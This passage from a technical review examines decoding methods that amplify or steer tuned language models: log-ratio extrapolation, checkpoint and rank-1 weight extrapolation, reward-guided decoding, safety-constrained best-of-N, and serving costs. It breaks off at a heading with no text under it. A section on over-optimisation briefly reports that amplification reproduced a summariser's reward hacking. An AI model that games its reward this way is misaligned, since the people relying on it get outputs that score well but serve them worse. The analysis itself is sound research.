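Replacing tokens can copy the tuned model, but it isn't obvious how this could surpass it. Huang and colleagues therefore amplify its behaviour at the selected positions, which they call selective extrapolation. Its simplest form is the log-ratio gate described earlier, which redraws a token sampled from the tuned model only if the token's log-ratio is below a threshold τ. They applied this to DAPO-32B with γ = 0.1 and sampled 32 solutions to each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems.

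| Threshold τ | Tokens changed | Accuracy | Correct solutions out of 960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No amplification | 0% | 52.50% | 504 |
| −0.5 | 1.8% | 53.96% | 518 |
| −0.2 | 5.2% | 55.31% | 531 |
| 0 | 20.0% | 55.10% | 529 |

At a strength as low as 0.1, most of any effect may come from the second draw rather than from amplification. If a token has a probability of 0.30 under the tuned model and a log-ratio of −0.5, the second draw lowers its probability to 0.09 without amplification and to 0.085 with it. The table has no run with the gate at γ = 0, so it can't separate the two effects.

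A second set of experiments does include that control. The first draw comes from the pretrained model, and the second comes from either the tuned model or the amplified distribution. The experiments cover five thresholds for each model, with γ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1 at each. The averages below are calculated from the full results.

| Model | Tuned model alone | Second draw from tuned model, average | Amplified, average | Amplified, best setting |
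|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-32B | 52.6 | 52.0 | 53.9 | 55.4 |
| ORZ-32B | 46.2 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 47.5 |
| UniReason-14B | 54.6 | 53.5 | 54.3 | 55.8 |

The headline comparison uses each model's best setting, chosen on the test problems themselves. Averaged over all ten settings, amplification beats the tuned model only for DAPO-32B, by 1.3 points, and falls slightly short for the other two. Amplification beats the matching unamplified run in 26 of 30 comparisons, so the log-ratio probably helps. For two of the three models, though, it mainly recovers the performance lost by starting from the pretrained model.

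The same pattern appears on Minerva, a set of 272 university-level science problems. Amplified runs scored higher than the matching unamplified ones in 10 of 12 comparisons, and both exceptions were with ORZ-32B at γ = 0.1.

### How uncertain a gain of three points is

The best result in the first table is 27 more correct solutions out of 960. If each problem has its own probability *p* of a correct solution, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is

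$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,\overline{p(1-p)}}{960}},$$

where the bar denotes an average over the 30 problems. If every *p* were about one half, the standard error would be 2.3 points. Competition problems tend to be easy or nearly impossible for a given model, which makes the average of *p*(1 − *p*) smaller. At a plausible 0.12, the standard error is 1.6 points, and the 95% interval for the gain of 2.8 points runs from −0.3 to 5.9.

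That calculation assumes the test is repeated on the same 30 problems, but the benefit may vary from problem to problem. If it varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the choice of problems would add an error of 10/√30, or 1.8 points, and bring the total to between 2.4 and 2.9 points. Sampling more solutions per problem would not reduce this part of the error, so a better test needs more problems.

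The DAPO-32B result is encouraging but does not establish a gain. The amplified model scored higher than the unamplified model at all three thresholds, but all three comparisons use the same baseline run. If that run scored low by chance, all three thresholds would look good. Zhang and colleagues report six evaluations of the same tuned model on AIME 2025, with 16 solutions per problem, in which accuracy ranged from 20.4% to 23.3%.

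### When amplification must help

Huang and colleagues also prove that amplification helps in a simplified setting. The setting has a single prompt, and the model has a separate logit $\theta_y$ for every possible response *y*. Each step of training with the natural policy gradient adds η times a response's advantage to its logit, where the advantage is the reward *R(y)* minus the model's current average reward. Under these conditions, some positive γ gives a higher average reward than the tuned model's, unless all responses have the same reward.

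The average reward is the same for all responses at a given step, so it cancels when two responses are compared. After *t* steps,

$$p_t(y)\;\propto\;p_0(y)\,e^{\eta t R(y)}.$$

This is the optimum of KL-penalised training with β = 1/(η*t*), even though the training here has no penalty. Amplifying with γ replaces *t* with (1 + γ)*t*, so it gives exactly the model that longer training would have produced. If training raised the share of correct responses from 20% to 50%, it multiplied their odds by four, and γ = 1 multiplies them by four again, to give 80%. The average reward increases with *t* at a rate proportional to the variance of the reward, so every positive γ raises the average reward in this setting, which is a stronger result than the theorem.

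Real training departs from the setting in several ways:

- A network's parameters are shared, so an update for one response changes the probabilities of others, including responses to other prompts.
- Each step uses a small sample of responses, so a correct solution that never appears in a sample gets no direct reinforcement.
- DAPO clips its updates and uses a different optimiser, so the logits do not move by exact multiples of the advantage.
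- The theorem concerns whole responses, while selective extrapolation changes one token at a time.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the proof requires every update to move the logits consistently in the direction of the reward. They found negligible log-ratios at most tokens, so they amplify only where the log-ratio is clearly negative. The theorem explains why amplification might help, but it doesn't guarantee that it will help a particular reasoning model, and it doesn't specify how large γ should be.

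### Extrapolating along a training run

In the simplified setting, log-ratios between responses grow in proportion to training steps. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Steps are Informative*, found a similar pattern in real runs. They took fixed solutions to AIME problems, measured each token's log-probability at successive checkpoints, and fitted a straight line against the training step. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the GRPO algorithm, the line explained a median of 83% of the variation in a token's log-probability and 85% of the variation in a weight. In an SFT run, the figures were 34% and 43%, but that run used a different model and a learning rate a thousand times higher.

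If the changes are nearly linear, two checkpoints from one run can predict a later one. With logits *h* from steps *t*₀ and *t*₁, the prediction for step *t′* is

$$h_{t'}=h_{t_0}+\frac{t'-t_0}{t_1-t_0}\,(h_{t_1}-h_{t_0}).$$

This is amplification with the checkpoint at *t*₁ as the tuned model, the one at *t*₀ as the reference, and γ = (*t′* − *t*₁)/(*t*₁ − *t*₀). Predicting step 900 from steps 0 and 300 requires γ = 2.

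Extrapolating outputs in this way raised average accuracy from 0.4479 to 0.4667. The comparison is with the model that standard reinforcement learning produced, not the checkpoint at *t*₁. The checkpoints come from DeepScaleR, an open project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Wang and colleagues do not give the step number of the comparison model, the two steps they extrapolated from, or the multiplier.

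Those details matter because the researchers attribute the gain to avoiding damage late in training, when a model can overfit or lose nearly all variety in its output. If the comparison model had already declined, an earlier checkpoint might have scored as well without extrapolation. The 1.9-point gain is evidence that extrapolation can beat continued training, but weaker evidence that it can beat the best checkpoint of a run.

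Extrapolating the weights mostly saved training time. Extrapolation from the weights at steps 0 and 300 raised accuracy on AIME 2024 to a peak of about 0.36 at the equivalent of step 900, after which accuracy fell. Standard training reached 0.349 after 800 steps and 0.383 after 1,200. The best extrapolated model therefore roughly matched one trained for several hundred more steps, but was worse than the one trained for 1,200.

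Alternating between training and extrapolation kept the errors smaller. When 20 real steps alternated with 100 extrapolated ones, the model passed an accuracy of 0.38 after 180 real steps, compared with 1,100 for standard training. Raising the learning rate tenfold instead lowered accuracy from 0.42 to 0.32. Wang and colleagues explain that single updates are very noisy, so enlarging each one enlarges the noise, while taking the difference over many steps averages much of it out.

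### Keeping only the main direction of change

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, remove more of the noise before extrapolating. For each weight matrix, their method, RELEX, collects the changes at every early checkpoint and finds the single direction that accounts for most of the change. It then fits a straight line to the distance moved along that direction and extends the line to a later training step. The extrapolation is rank-1 because it keeps only one direction of change for each matrix.

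The comparison with the two methods of Wang and colleagues used only the first 15–20% of a 500-step run. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 19.1 | 26.2 | 30.8 |
| Outputs extrapolated | 25.0 | 36.7 | 40.7 |
| Weights extrapolated | 28.3 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| Rank-1 extrapolation | 30.0 | 43.0 | 46.2 |
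| Full RLVR training | 28.4 | 42.3 | 47.1 |

Output extrapolation did worst on all three models and never matched full training. The strength of the extrapolation is a likely reason, since going from step 75 to step 500 requires γ of at least 5.7 and the formula has no plausibility filter. On the MATH benchmark, output extrapolation scored 79.2% for the 4B model, below the 79.6% that RELEX reached at the equivalent of step 100, so it may have added nothing to the early checkpoint.

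Rank-1 extrapolation roughly matched full training with a fifth of the training or less. For the two smaller models, however, the researchers tried four different numbers of early training steps on the MATH test problems and reported the best result, so the small leads over full training may not hold on new problems.

Extrapolating too far can also reduce accuracy. Using the first 50 steps of the 8B run, RELEX scored 84.7% on MATH when extrapolated to the equivalent of step 500, but 22.7% at step 1,000, below the pretrained model's 73.9%.

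The method also doesn't closely predict the weights that training would have produced. At step 500, the extrapolated weight changes for the 1.5B model were 2.7 times as large as the real ones, and their cosine similarity to the real changes was only 0.35, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Quite different weight changes can evidently give similar accuracy.

The results are less favourable once training has finished. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, reduced each matrix's total change to its largest rank-1 component and rescaled that component to the size of the full change. The resulting models were on average about 99% as accurate as the fully trained ones. Because this figure is a ratio of accuracies, it overstates the share of the training gain that the component recovers.

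When Cai and colleagues varied the component's size, accuracy peaked at about 70% of its full size, so their results give no reason to enlarge it further. In the OPDArena experiments, too, moving past the trained weights often lowered accuracy in mathematics. Extrapolation seems most useful when the training it replaces would have helped.

### New ability or more reliable use of old ability

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches models new ways to reason or makes them use existing ones more reliably. The answer affects what amplification can achieve. Amplification helps when the tuned model already solves a problem in some attempts, because it makes those solutions more likely, but tripling the odds of a solution that appears once in a million attempts makes no practical difference.

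Power sampling tests one simple version of the second view, in which RLVR only sharpens the pretrained model's distribution. If that were so, the pretrained model could match the tuned one by sampling its own likelier solutions more often. Power sampling repeatedly rewrites part of a draft and keeps or rejects each rewrite so that, in the long run, whole solutions appear in proportion to a power of their probability. Karan and Du, who introduced the method, reported results on MATH-500 close to those of reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues ran it on the pretrained Qwen3-4B with Karan and Du's settings, including a power of 4.

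| Problems | Ordinary sampling | Greedy decoding | Power sampling | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.6 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 22.9 |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18% of the gain from training for this model, and at most 27% for the other two models tested. On the harder AIME problems, it gave no consistent improvement. The log-ratio therefore seems to contain more than sharpening, and a lower temperature alone is unlikely to replace it.

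The sampler only approximates its target, so the test does not completely rule out sharpening. The share of AIME solutions with no final answer also rose from 12% to 22%, so some of the losses may come from the sampler or the length limit.

Pass@k results better support the view that RLVR makes existing abilities more reliable. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, in which pretrained models caught up with their tuned versions when both had many attempts. Zhang and colleagues found the same on the 120 AIME problems.

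| Model and method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, pretrained | 10.3 | 31.0 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, tuned | 19.8 | 39.4 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, pretrained with tuned choices at disagreements | 19.0 | 41.7 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, pretrained | 19.8 | 38.6 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned | 28.3 | 50.1 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, pretrained with tuned choices at disagreements | 27.2 | 51.7 | 72.5 |

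Luck may explain part of the pretrained models' recovery. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Varied wrong answers make a lucky hit more likely, and the pretrained 4B model gave 9.4 different answers per 16 attempts on average, while the tuned one gave 8.0. A correct final answer after hundreds of attempts is therefore weak evidence that the model could already solve the problem by reasoning.

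Wang and colleagues argue that linear training dynamics also support the view that RLVR amplifies existing behaviour. But they measured token probabilities only on solutions written by the starting model. These measurements can show whether existing behaviour became more or less likely, but not whether training introduced a kind of solution that the starting model would never have written.

According to Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, the answer depends on what the starting model can already do. Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Qu taught small models both operations separately, gave some of them worked examples that combined the operations, and then trained them all with GRPO on problems that required two to four operations in sequence.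 The results for Qwen3-1.7B were:

| Worked combinations | pass@1, before → after GRPO | pass@64, before → after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

Without any worked combinations, the model performed each operation perfectly but never produced a complete correct solution, so reinforcement learning had nothing to reward and there is no useful log-ratio to amplify. With 100 examples, training enabled the model to solve many problems it had previously failed in all 64 attempts. With 300, training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

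One model, Gemma-3-1B, learned to combine the operations without worked examples, although it had solved none of the test problems beforehand. Qu found that it had occasionally solved 6 of 2,000 training problems, and those rare successes were apparently enough. RLVR can build on solutions too rare to appear in an ordinary test. The experiment used small models and an artificial task, so it doesn't establish how often this happens in mathematics or programming.

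The 100-example model also shows that training can leave amplification little room to improve results. After GRPO, it got 45.2% of attempts right and solved 48.2% of problems at least once in 64 attempts, so it solved most problems either nearly every time or never. Qwen3-4B has much more room on AIME, where it gets 19.8% of attempts right and solves 61.4% of problems at least once in 256 attempts.

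For selective extrapolation, Huang and colleagues report only average accuracy, so its effect on pass@k is unknown. Someone who plans to draw many solutions and check them should measure pass@k directly, because less tuning may work better than more. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the 4B decoder that used the tuned model's choice at only 4% of positions solved 6.1 percentage points more of the problems in 256 attempts than the tuned model did (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0).

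## Decoding with a separate reward model

Anyone who draws many responses from a tuned model has to choose among them, and a reward model can make that choice. It can also steer the text one token at a time, as a log-ratio does. In both kinds of steering, software multiplies a starting model's probabilities by the exponential of a weighted score:

$$p(v)\;\propto\;p_{\text{start}}(v)\,e^{w\,s(v)}.$$

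This formula gives amplification when the starting model is the tuned model, *s* is the log-ratio and *w* is γ. In reward-guided decoding, *s* instead comes from a separately trained reward or value model. The formula has the same form as the optimum of KL-penalised training, with *w* in place of 1/β.

### When the two scores disagree

Suppose a user writes, "You can see the Great Wall from the Moon, right?" Preference tuning has made the language model a little more agreeable. A value model trained on separate accuracy data predicts an average score of 0.9 for answers that open with "No" and 0.2 for those that open with "Yes".

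| First word | Reference | Tuned | Log-ratio | Value | Amplified, γ = 1 | Value-guided, *w* = 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| No | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Every positive γ makes "No" less likely, because tuning made it less likely. The value model multiplies the odds of "No" by $e^{2\times0.7}$, or about 4, which is enough to outweigh the effect of tuning. But if the value model had also been trained to favour agreement, it would have made "Yes" even more likely.

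### Why unfinished text is hard to score

The example assumed that a single word has a value. Developers usually train reward models on complete responses, and "No" can begin either a helpful correction or a rude dismissal. The decoder therefore needs an estimate of the reward still to come.

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, apply an ordinary reward model to the unfinished text anyway. At each step, they append each of the *k* most probable tokens, score the results, and add *w* times the reward to the language model's score. They used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, with *w* = 1.5 and *k* = 10. The average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding. That percentage means little, since the zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary and they used the same reward model to steer the text and to evaluate it.

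ARGS has done badly in later comparisons. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) found that longer ARGS responses often turned into gibberish, and attributes this to using a reward model trained on complete responses to score partial ones. Another method, Transfer-Q, extends the text after each candidate token and scores the longer version. In *GenARM*'s test, Transfer-Q took 131 seconds to generate 128 tokens, compared with 8 seconds for ARGS. It looked only 20 tokens ahead, so the reward model was still scoring unfinished responses.

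### Learning a value for partial text

In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) train a second network to predict the value of a partial text, defined as the average reward of the starting model's completions. One way to train it is to sample completions, score them, and fit the network's prediction at every position to the final score. Scores vary between completions of the same text, but predicting their average minimises the squared error. Alternatively, developers can use the fact that a text's value equals the average value one token later, which lets them train on existing responses instead of sampling new ones.

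The plain average is the right value only for weak steering. Suppose half the completions after token *a* earn 1 and half earn 0, while every completion after token *b* earns 0.6. The averages, 0.5 and 0.6, favour *b*, but a strongly steered decoder would later avoid the bad completions after *a*. The value function in the theory of penalised training accounts for this, and at β = 0.1 it gives 0.93 for *a* and 0.6 for *b*. Mudgal and colleagues note that their token-level objective is more restrictive than the objective for whole responses.

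Training a network to predict the same final score at every position can also make it hardly react to anything after the opening words. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, require only that the average prediction over a response match its reward. To compare the losses, they inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple." halfway through ordinary chat responses. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 network scored the phrase 4.8 standard deviations below the rest of the text with their loss, and 1.3 below with the usual loss.

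A true value should stay low after the nonsense because the nonsense is still part of the response. Their network has therefore probably learned something closer to a reward for each token, but it still steers better than one trained with the usual loss. On AlpacaEval prompts, pretrained Qwen3-1.7B had a reward score of 1.81 without steering, 3.13 with the usual loss and 5.53 with theirs. ARGS lowered the score to −9.57.

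### A reward model made of token probabilities

GenARM avoids the problem by using a language model as the reward model. The reward of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities under that model, so every token has a score of its own. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues train the model on preference pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, then decode with

$$p(v)\;\propto\;p_{\text{start}}(v)\,p_r(v)^{1/\beta}.$$

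Log *p*ᵣ is the log-ratio of the reward model to a reference that gives every token the same probability, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the choice of token. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues prove that some reward of this form can guide a model to any distribution over whole responses that an ordinary reward could. The proof does not cover their decoder, which normalises at each token and so has the same error as amplification.

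GenARM leaves out a real reference model, so it keeps what the reward model and the starting model share, which amplification would subtract. In its first experiment, both models began as the same SFT checkpoint, and β was 1. If reward training had changed nothing, the decoder would have squared the SFT model's probabilities, which is the same as halving the temperature. A gain over the SFT model could therefore be partly due to this sharpening.

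On 300 HH-RLHF prompts, GPT-4 preferred GenARM to ARGS 69% of the time, counting ties as half. Against a model trained with DPO on the same data, GenARM scored 51%, which is too close to 50% to show a difference at this sample size. With a 7B reward model guiding the 70B Tülu 2 SFT model, GenARM closed more than 70% of the gap to the 70B DPO model on AlpacaEval.

### Scoring only complete responses

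Best-of-N sidesteps unfinished text altogether, because the reward model sees nothing until all N responses are complete. It is limited by what the model happens to sample. Its KL divergence from the starting model is at most

$$\log N-\frac{N-1}{N},$$

which is 1.8 for 16 samples and only 5.9 for 1,024. Mudgal and colleagues also tried an intermediate version that samples *K* short blocks of text, keeps the one with the highest predicted value, and continues from there. It reached the same reward as best-of-N with up to ten times fewer samples.

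Soft best-of-N generates N responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of its weighted reward. As N grows, this approaches the exact optimum for whole responses, without the per-token error. It applies the formula most faithfully, but generating N responses takes more compute.

Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, reduce the expense by letting a small model write drafts. They work on mathematics and science problems, one reasoning step at a time, with a process reward model, which developers train to score partial solutions. Each draft step receives the score

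$$r+\frac{1}{\beta}\,\big[\log p_{\text{large}}-\log p_{\text{small}}\big].$$

The log-ratio here corrects for the small model having written the draft, and is unrelated to tuning. If the chosen step scores below 0.5, the large model generates new candidates. With β = 20, a correct step loses 0.5 points if the large model assigns it a probability $e^{10}$ times lower than the small model does, so the software can reject good reasoning because of its wording. Geuter and colleagues show an example.

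### Results on models that are already tuned

Much of this research starts from pretrained or SFT models, so steering replaces preference tuning rather than adding to it. Geuter and colleagues start from finished models. With a 1.7B Qwen3 model drafting for a 14B one and 16 candidates per step, their method generated 51% more steps per second than soft best-of-16 with the 14B model, with a 3% relative loss of accuracy. This shows that reward-guided selection can be faster, but not how much it improves a tuned model.

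Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, tested a more active search on several models, including the chat model Vicuna-7B. They added random noise to the internal state from which the model computes its logits, generated 32 complete responses, shifted the noise towards those that scored well, and repeated this for 32 rounds. On Vicuna, with prompts from the SHP dataset, the best response had an average reward of −1.46, compared with −1.78 for best-of-1,024 and −11.97 for ARGS. When GPT-4 compared the top two methods on 100 prompts, the new method won 35.3% of the time and best-of-1,024 won 34.3%.

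Hu and colleagues applied their value models to instruction-tuned Qwen3 and Llama 3 models as well as pretrained ones. The instruction-tuned models also improved, but less, which they attribute to those models' earlier alignment training. The one favourable comparison for amplification in this setting is that alignment-aware decoding matched best-of-50.

### Steering at a few junctions

Hu and colleagues also tested where the value model should act, comparing steering at random tokens, near the start of the response, where the model attends to distant text, and where the next-token distribution has high entropy. Steering at high-entropy tokens worked best. In nearly all their tests, performance peaked when they steered between 20% and 80% of tokens, and an entropy threshold of about 1.0 suited most models. Harmful prompts required steering a larger share of tokens than ordinary prompts did,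 because the model was uncertain more often.

The table shows results for steering pretrained models on AlpacaEval prompts. The reward score comes from a Skywork reward model, and GPT-4o rates answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | Judge | Pretrained | Steered everywhere | Steered at junctions | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Reward | 2.55 | 4.16 | 6.20 | 4.20 |
| | GPT-4o | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 | 6.95 |
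| Qwen3-4B | Reward | 2.39 | 9.70 | 11.07 | 10.06 |
| | GPT-4o | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 | 7.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Reward | −12.50 | 1.54 | 1.37 | 11.06 |
| | GPT-4o | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 | 7.37 |

Sparse steering does about as well as the developer's instruction tuning for the Qwen models, but it leaves Llama far behind its tuned version. The pretrained Llama models repeat themselves and echo the prompt, and choosing among their likely tokens cannot fully fix that.

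Hu and colleagues did not try the log-ratio as a gate, although it identified the important positions better than entropy did in the experiments on reasoning models. Someone with both checkpoints could use the log-ratio to decide where to steer and an outside reward to decide the direction.

### Balancing reward against safety

A separate reward also lets users pursue several aims at once. In GenARM, each aim has its own reward model, and users can reweight the aims without retraining. As *UniARM* (2026) explains, *PARM* (2025) trains a single reward model and combines parts of its parameters according to the user's preferences.

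Choosing the weights by hand does not guarantee safety. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) start instead from a limit on average harm. They train a reward model *r* for helpfulness and a cost model *c* for harm, and rank responses by *r* − λ*c*, where λ is the weight given to harm. At λ = 0.6, one extra point of harm cancels out 0.6 points of helpfulness.

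To set λ, they generate 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts. Raising λ never raises the expected cost in the exact solution, so a binary search finds the smallest λ that meets the limit. They tested several limits with best-of-20 on a Llama 3.2 3B model after SFT:

| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
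| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None | Not achievable |

Near a limit of −4.5, λ rises so steeply that helpfulness has little effect on the output. No value of λ can meet a limit of −5, because the model's own samples are not harmless enough. The limit also applies only to the average, so many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones.

Best-of-N gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the decoding methods. Under separate reward and cost models, all the token-level methods made the SFT model less helpful, and training with the same kind of safety constraint did better than any decoding method. These results favour scoring complete responses when the budget allows.

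### What a separate reward adds and requires

| Method | What has to exist first | What generation requires |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | The reference model | Both models' logits and a shared tokenizer |
| ARGS | A reward model | Logits, and *k* reward scores per token |
| Controlled decoding | A reward model and a value model trained on its scores | Logits, and a value for each candidate token |
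| GenARM | A reward model that predicts tokens | Both models' logits and a shared tokenizer |
| Best-of-N | A reward model | N complete responses as text |

Of these methods, only best-of-N works for customers of a closed model who see just its text output. It also suits people who have a tuned model but can't get the model it was tuned from.

The extra model needs its own training data. Hu and colleagues trained each value model on about 117,000 scored responses, which took a few hours on one GPU. A large dataset does not guarantee an accurate reward model. The one in the ARGS experiments was trained on 112,000 pairs and still ranked a quarter of the held-out pairs incorrectly.

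A small set of preference pairs about the intended task can help in choosing between amplification and a separate reward. If the log-ratio is usually higher for the better response, the tuning moved the model in the right direction and amplification may be enough. If it is higher for the worse response in the cases that matter, raising γ will make those cases worse, and correcting them takes a separate reward or more training. A new aim, such as a safety limit that the tuning data did not cover, also needs a separate reward.

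### Over-optimising the reward

Every reward model makes mistakes, and searching for high scores also finds responses that the model overrates. Suppose a score is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. On average, half of the highest-scoring of N responses' lead over a typical response then comes from quality and half from error. Quality still improves as N grows, but only half as fast as the score. If a few nonsensical responses get enormous scores, a larger N makes the search more likely to find one, and quality can fall.

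Two results fit this account. Steering pretrained Qwen3-4B at every token raised its reward score by 7.3 points, while GPT-4o's rating rose by 0.01. The reward model used for scoring was not the one used to train the value model, but both came from the Skywork series and may share biases. Kanai and colleagues steered with either UltraRM or Eurus, and always used UltraRM for the final score. Averaged over six combinations of model and dataset, their method's lead over best-of-1,024 was 0.53 when they steered with UltraRM and 0.20 when they steered with Eurus. Part of the larger lead therefore seems specific to the reward model used for steering. Across all twelve combinations of model, dataset and steering reward model, GPT-4 preferred their method's responses by an average of 5 percentage points.

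ARGS has a different problem. As Khanov and colleagues increased *w*, the average reward rose and then fell, even though the same reward model steered and scored the text. Over-optimisation alone would have kept that model's score high while quality suffered. The reward more likely fell because ARGS chose tokens that looked good in an unfinished text but led to a worse complete one.

Implicit rewards can also be over-optimised. In earlier experiments, a wider search for high log-ratios produced worse responses, and amplification reproduced a summariser's reward hacking. Amplification exaggerates errors that the tuned model already learned, whereas a separate reward model can introduce new ones. Steering with the reward model used in training offers little protection, because it applies that model's errors a second time.

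Strengths that are safe for steering with a reward model do not carry over to amplification with a log-ratio, because the scales differ. If a reward lies between 0 and 1 and *w* = 2, steering can change the odds between two tokens by at most a factor of 7.4 at each step. A log-ratio has no such limit, so amplification depends more on the plausibility filter.

KL divergence gives a rough common scale for comparing these methods. Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparisons to divergences below 10 over the whole response, because models beyond that point show clear signs of overfitting to the reward. Best-of-1,024 sampling cannot exceed 5.9, but token-level steering can go much further. For example, an amplified model that diverges from the tuned one by an average of 0.04 per token reaches 10 after 250 tokens.

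## Running cost, and training the amplified behaviour back in

Amplification requires extra computation for every token. Developers can reduce this by sharing parts of the two models or by running one of them less often. They can also train a single model to imitate the amplified output, which replaces the recurring computation with a one-time training run.

### What a second model costs

Amplification takes two passes through a network to generate each token, instead of the usual one. When a GPU serves few users at once, it spends most of each pass reading the weights from memory, so a second set of weights roughly doubles the time per token. Two 8-billion-parameter models stored at 16 bits occupy 32 GB, compared with 16 GB for one.

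Each model also needs its own key-value cache. For every token, each layer computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers that it uses again when processing later tokens. Storing them in the cache avoids reprocessing the whole text at every step. For Llama 3 8B, the cache grows by about 0.13 MB per token, or 1 GB for a text of 8,000 tokens. An 80 GB GPU can hold the caches for about 60 texts of that length alongside one such model, but only about 23 alongside two.

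Berdoz and colleagues found that, on a single GPU, alignment-aware decoding ran at about half the speed of greedy decoding on the three types they tried. With OLMo-2-7B, it ran at 0.59 of greedy speed. With two GPUs working in parallel, it reached about 0.75. This shortens the wait for an answer but uses more hardware per token, because the speed per GPU is about 0.375 of greedy speed, compared with about 0.5 when one GPU runs both models.

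### Sharing weights and skipping passes

If the tuned model is a LoRA adapter on top of the reference model, one copy of the weights can produce both predictions, the tuned one with the adapter on and the reference one with it off. The adapters that Berdoz and colleagues trained would add about 38 million parameters, or 75 MB, to an 8B Llama model, so storing both models takes hardly more memory than storing one. The pair still needs two passes, each with its own cache because the adapter changes the keys and values. Software that runs both passes as one batch reads the shared weights only once, which should remove much of the slowdown on a lightly loaded GPU. Berdoz and colleagues do not report a speed for this arrangement.

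An entropy gate needs only the tuned model's prediction, so the software can skip the reference model wherever the gate stays closed. Before the next amplified token, the reference model must still process the tokens it missed in order to fill its cache, but it can process them together. On a lightly loaded GPU, a pass over five tokens takes little longer than a pass over one. If the gate opens at 20% of positions, 100 tokens take 100 passes through the tuned model and 20 through the reference model, so generation takes about 1.2 times as long as ordinary decoding instead of twice as long. Skipping does not reduce the total arithmetic, so a busy server gains much less.

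A log-ratio gate needs the reference model's probability for every token, so it cannot skip any positions. But it can check several tokens at once, as speculative sampling does.

### Drafting several tokens ahead

Speculative sampling speeds up a large model by having a small one draft several tokens. The large model then scores the whole draft in one pass, and the software accepts each token with probability

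$$\min\!\left(1,\frac{p_{\text{large}}(v)}{p_{\text{small}}(v)}\right).$$

At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from a corrected distribution. The output then follows the large model's distribution exactly.

The tuned model could draft for its own amplified version in the same way, with the reference model scoring each draft in one pass. Selective extrapolation left about 95% of the tuned model's tokens unchanged in its most accurate run. At that rate, a six-token draft would take seven passes and yield 5.3 tokens on average, or 1.32 passes per token instead of 2. This is an idealised estimate for a lightly loaded GPU.

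Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, built and timed a related system. Their log-ratio compares a small model before and after DPO, and their large model has had no preference tuning, so the system emulates fine-tuning rather than amplifying it. The tuned small model writes the drafts. Under the standard acceptance rule, a 6.7-billion-parameter model accepted 33% of the tokens drafted by a 125-million-parameter model before tuning, and 8% after. They therefore put the small model's probability from before DPO in the rule's denominator, so that a token is no longer less likely to be accepted because tuning raised its probability.

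The table gives seconds per response of up to 128 tokens.

| Large model | Ordinary decoding | Shifted draft model | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5 | 10.7 | 58.0 (N = 10) |
| OPT 6.7B | 5.5 | 7.8 | 22.7 (N = 5) |
| OPT 13B | 9.5 | 13.6 | 69.4 (N = 5) |

Li, Wu and colleagues report speed-ups of 2.9 to 5.4 times over best-of-N. Their method takes 1.4 to 1.6 times as long as ordinary decoding. It raised the reward score of all three models, though best-of-10 scored higher on Llama.

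They also claim that the sampler reproduces the exact optimum of penalised training, but their proof leaves out the normalising constants. Suppose the small model gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5 before DPO, and 0.9 and 0.1 after it, while the large model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The intended distribution is 0.973 and 0.027, but the sampler produces 0.96 and 0.04.

### Training on amplified responses

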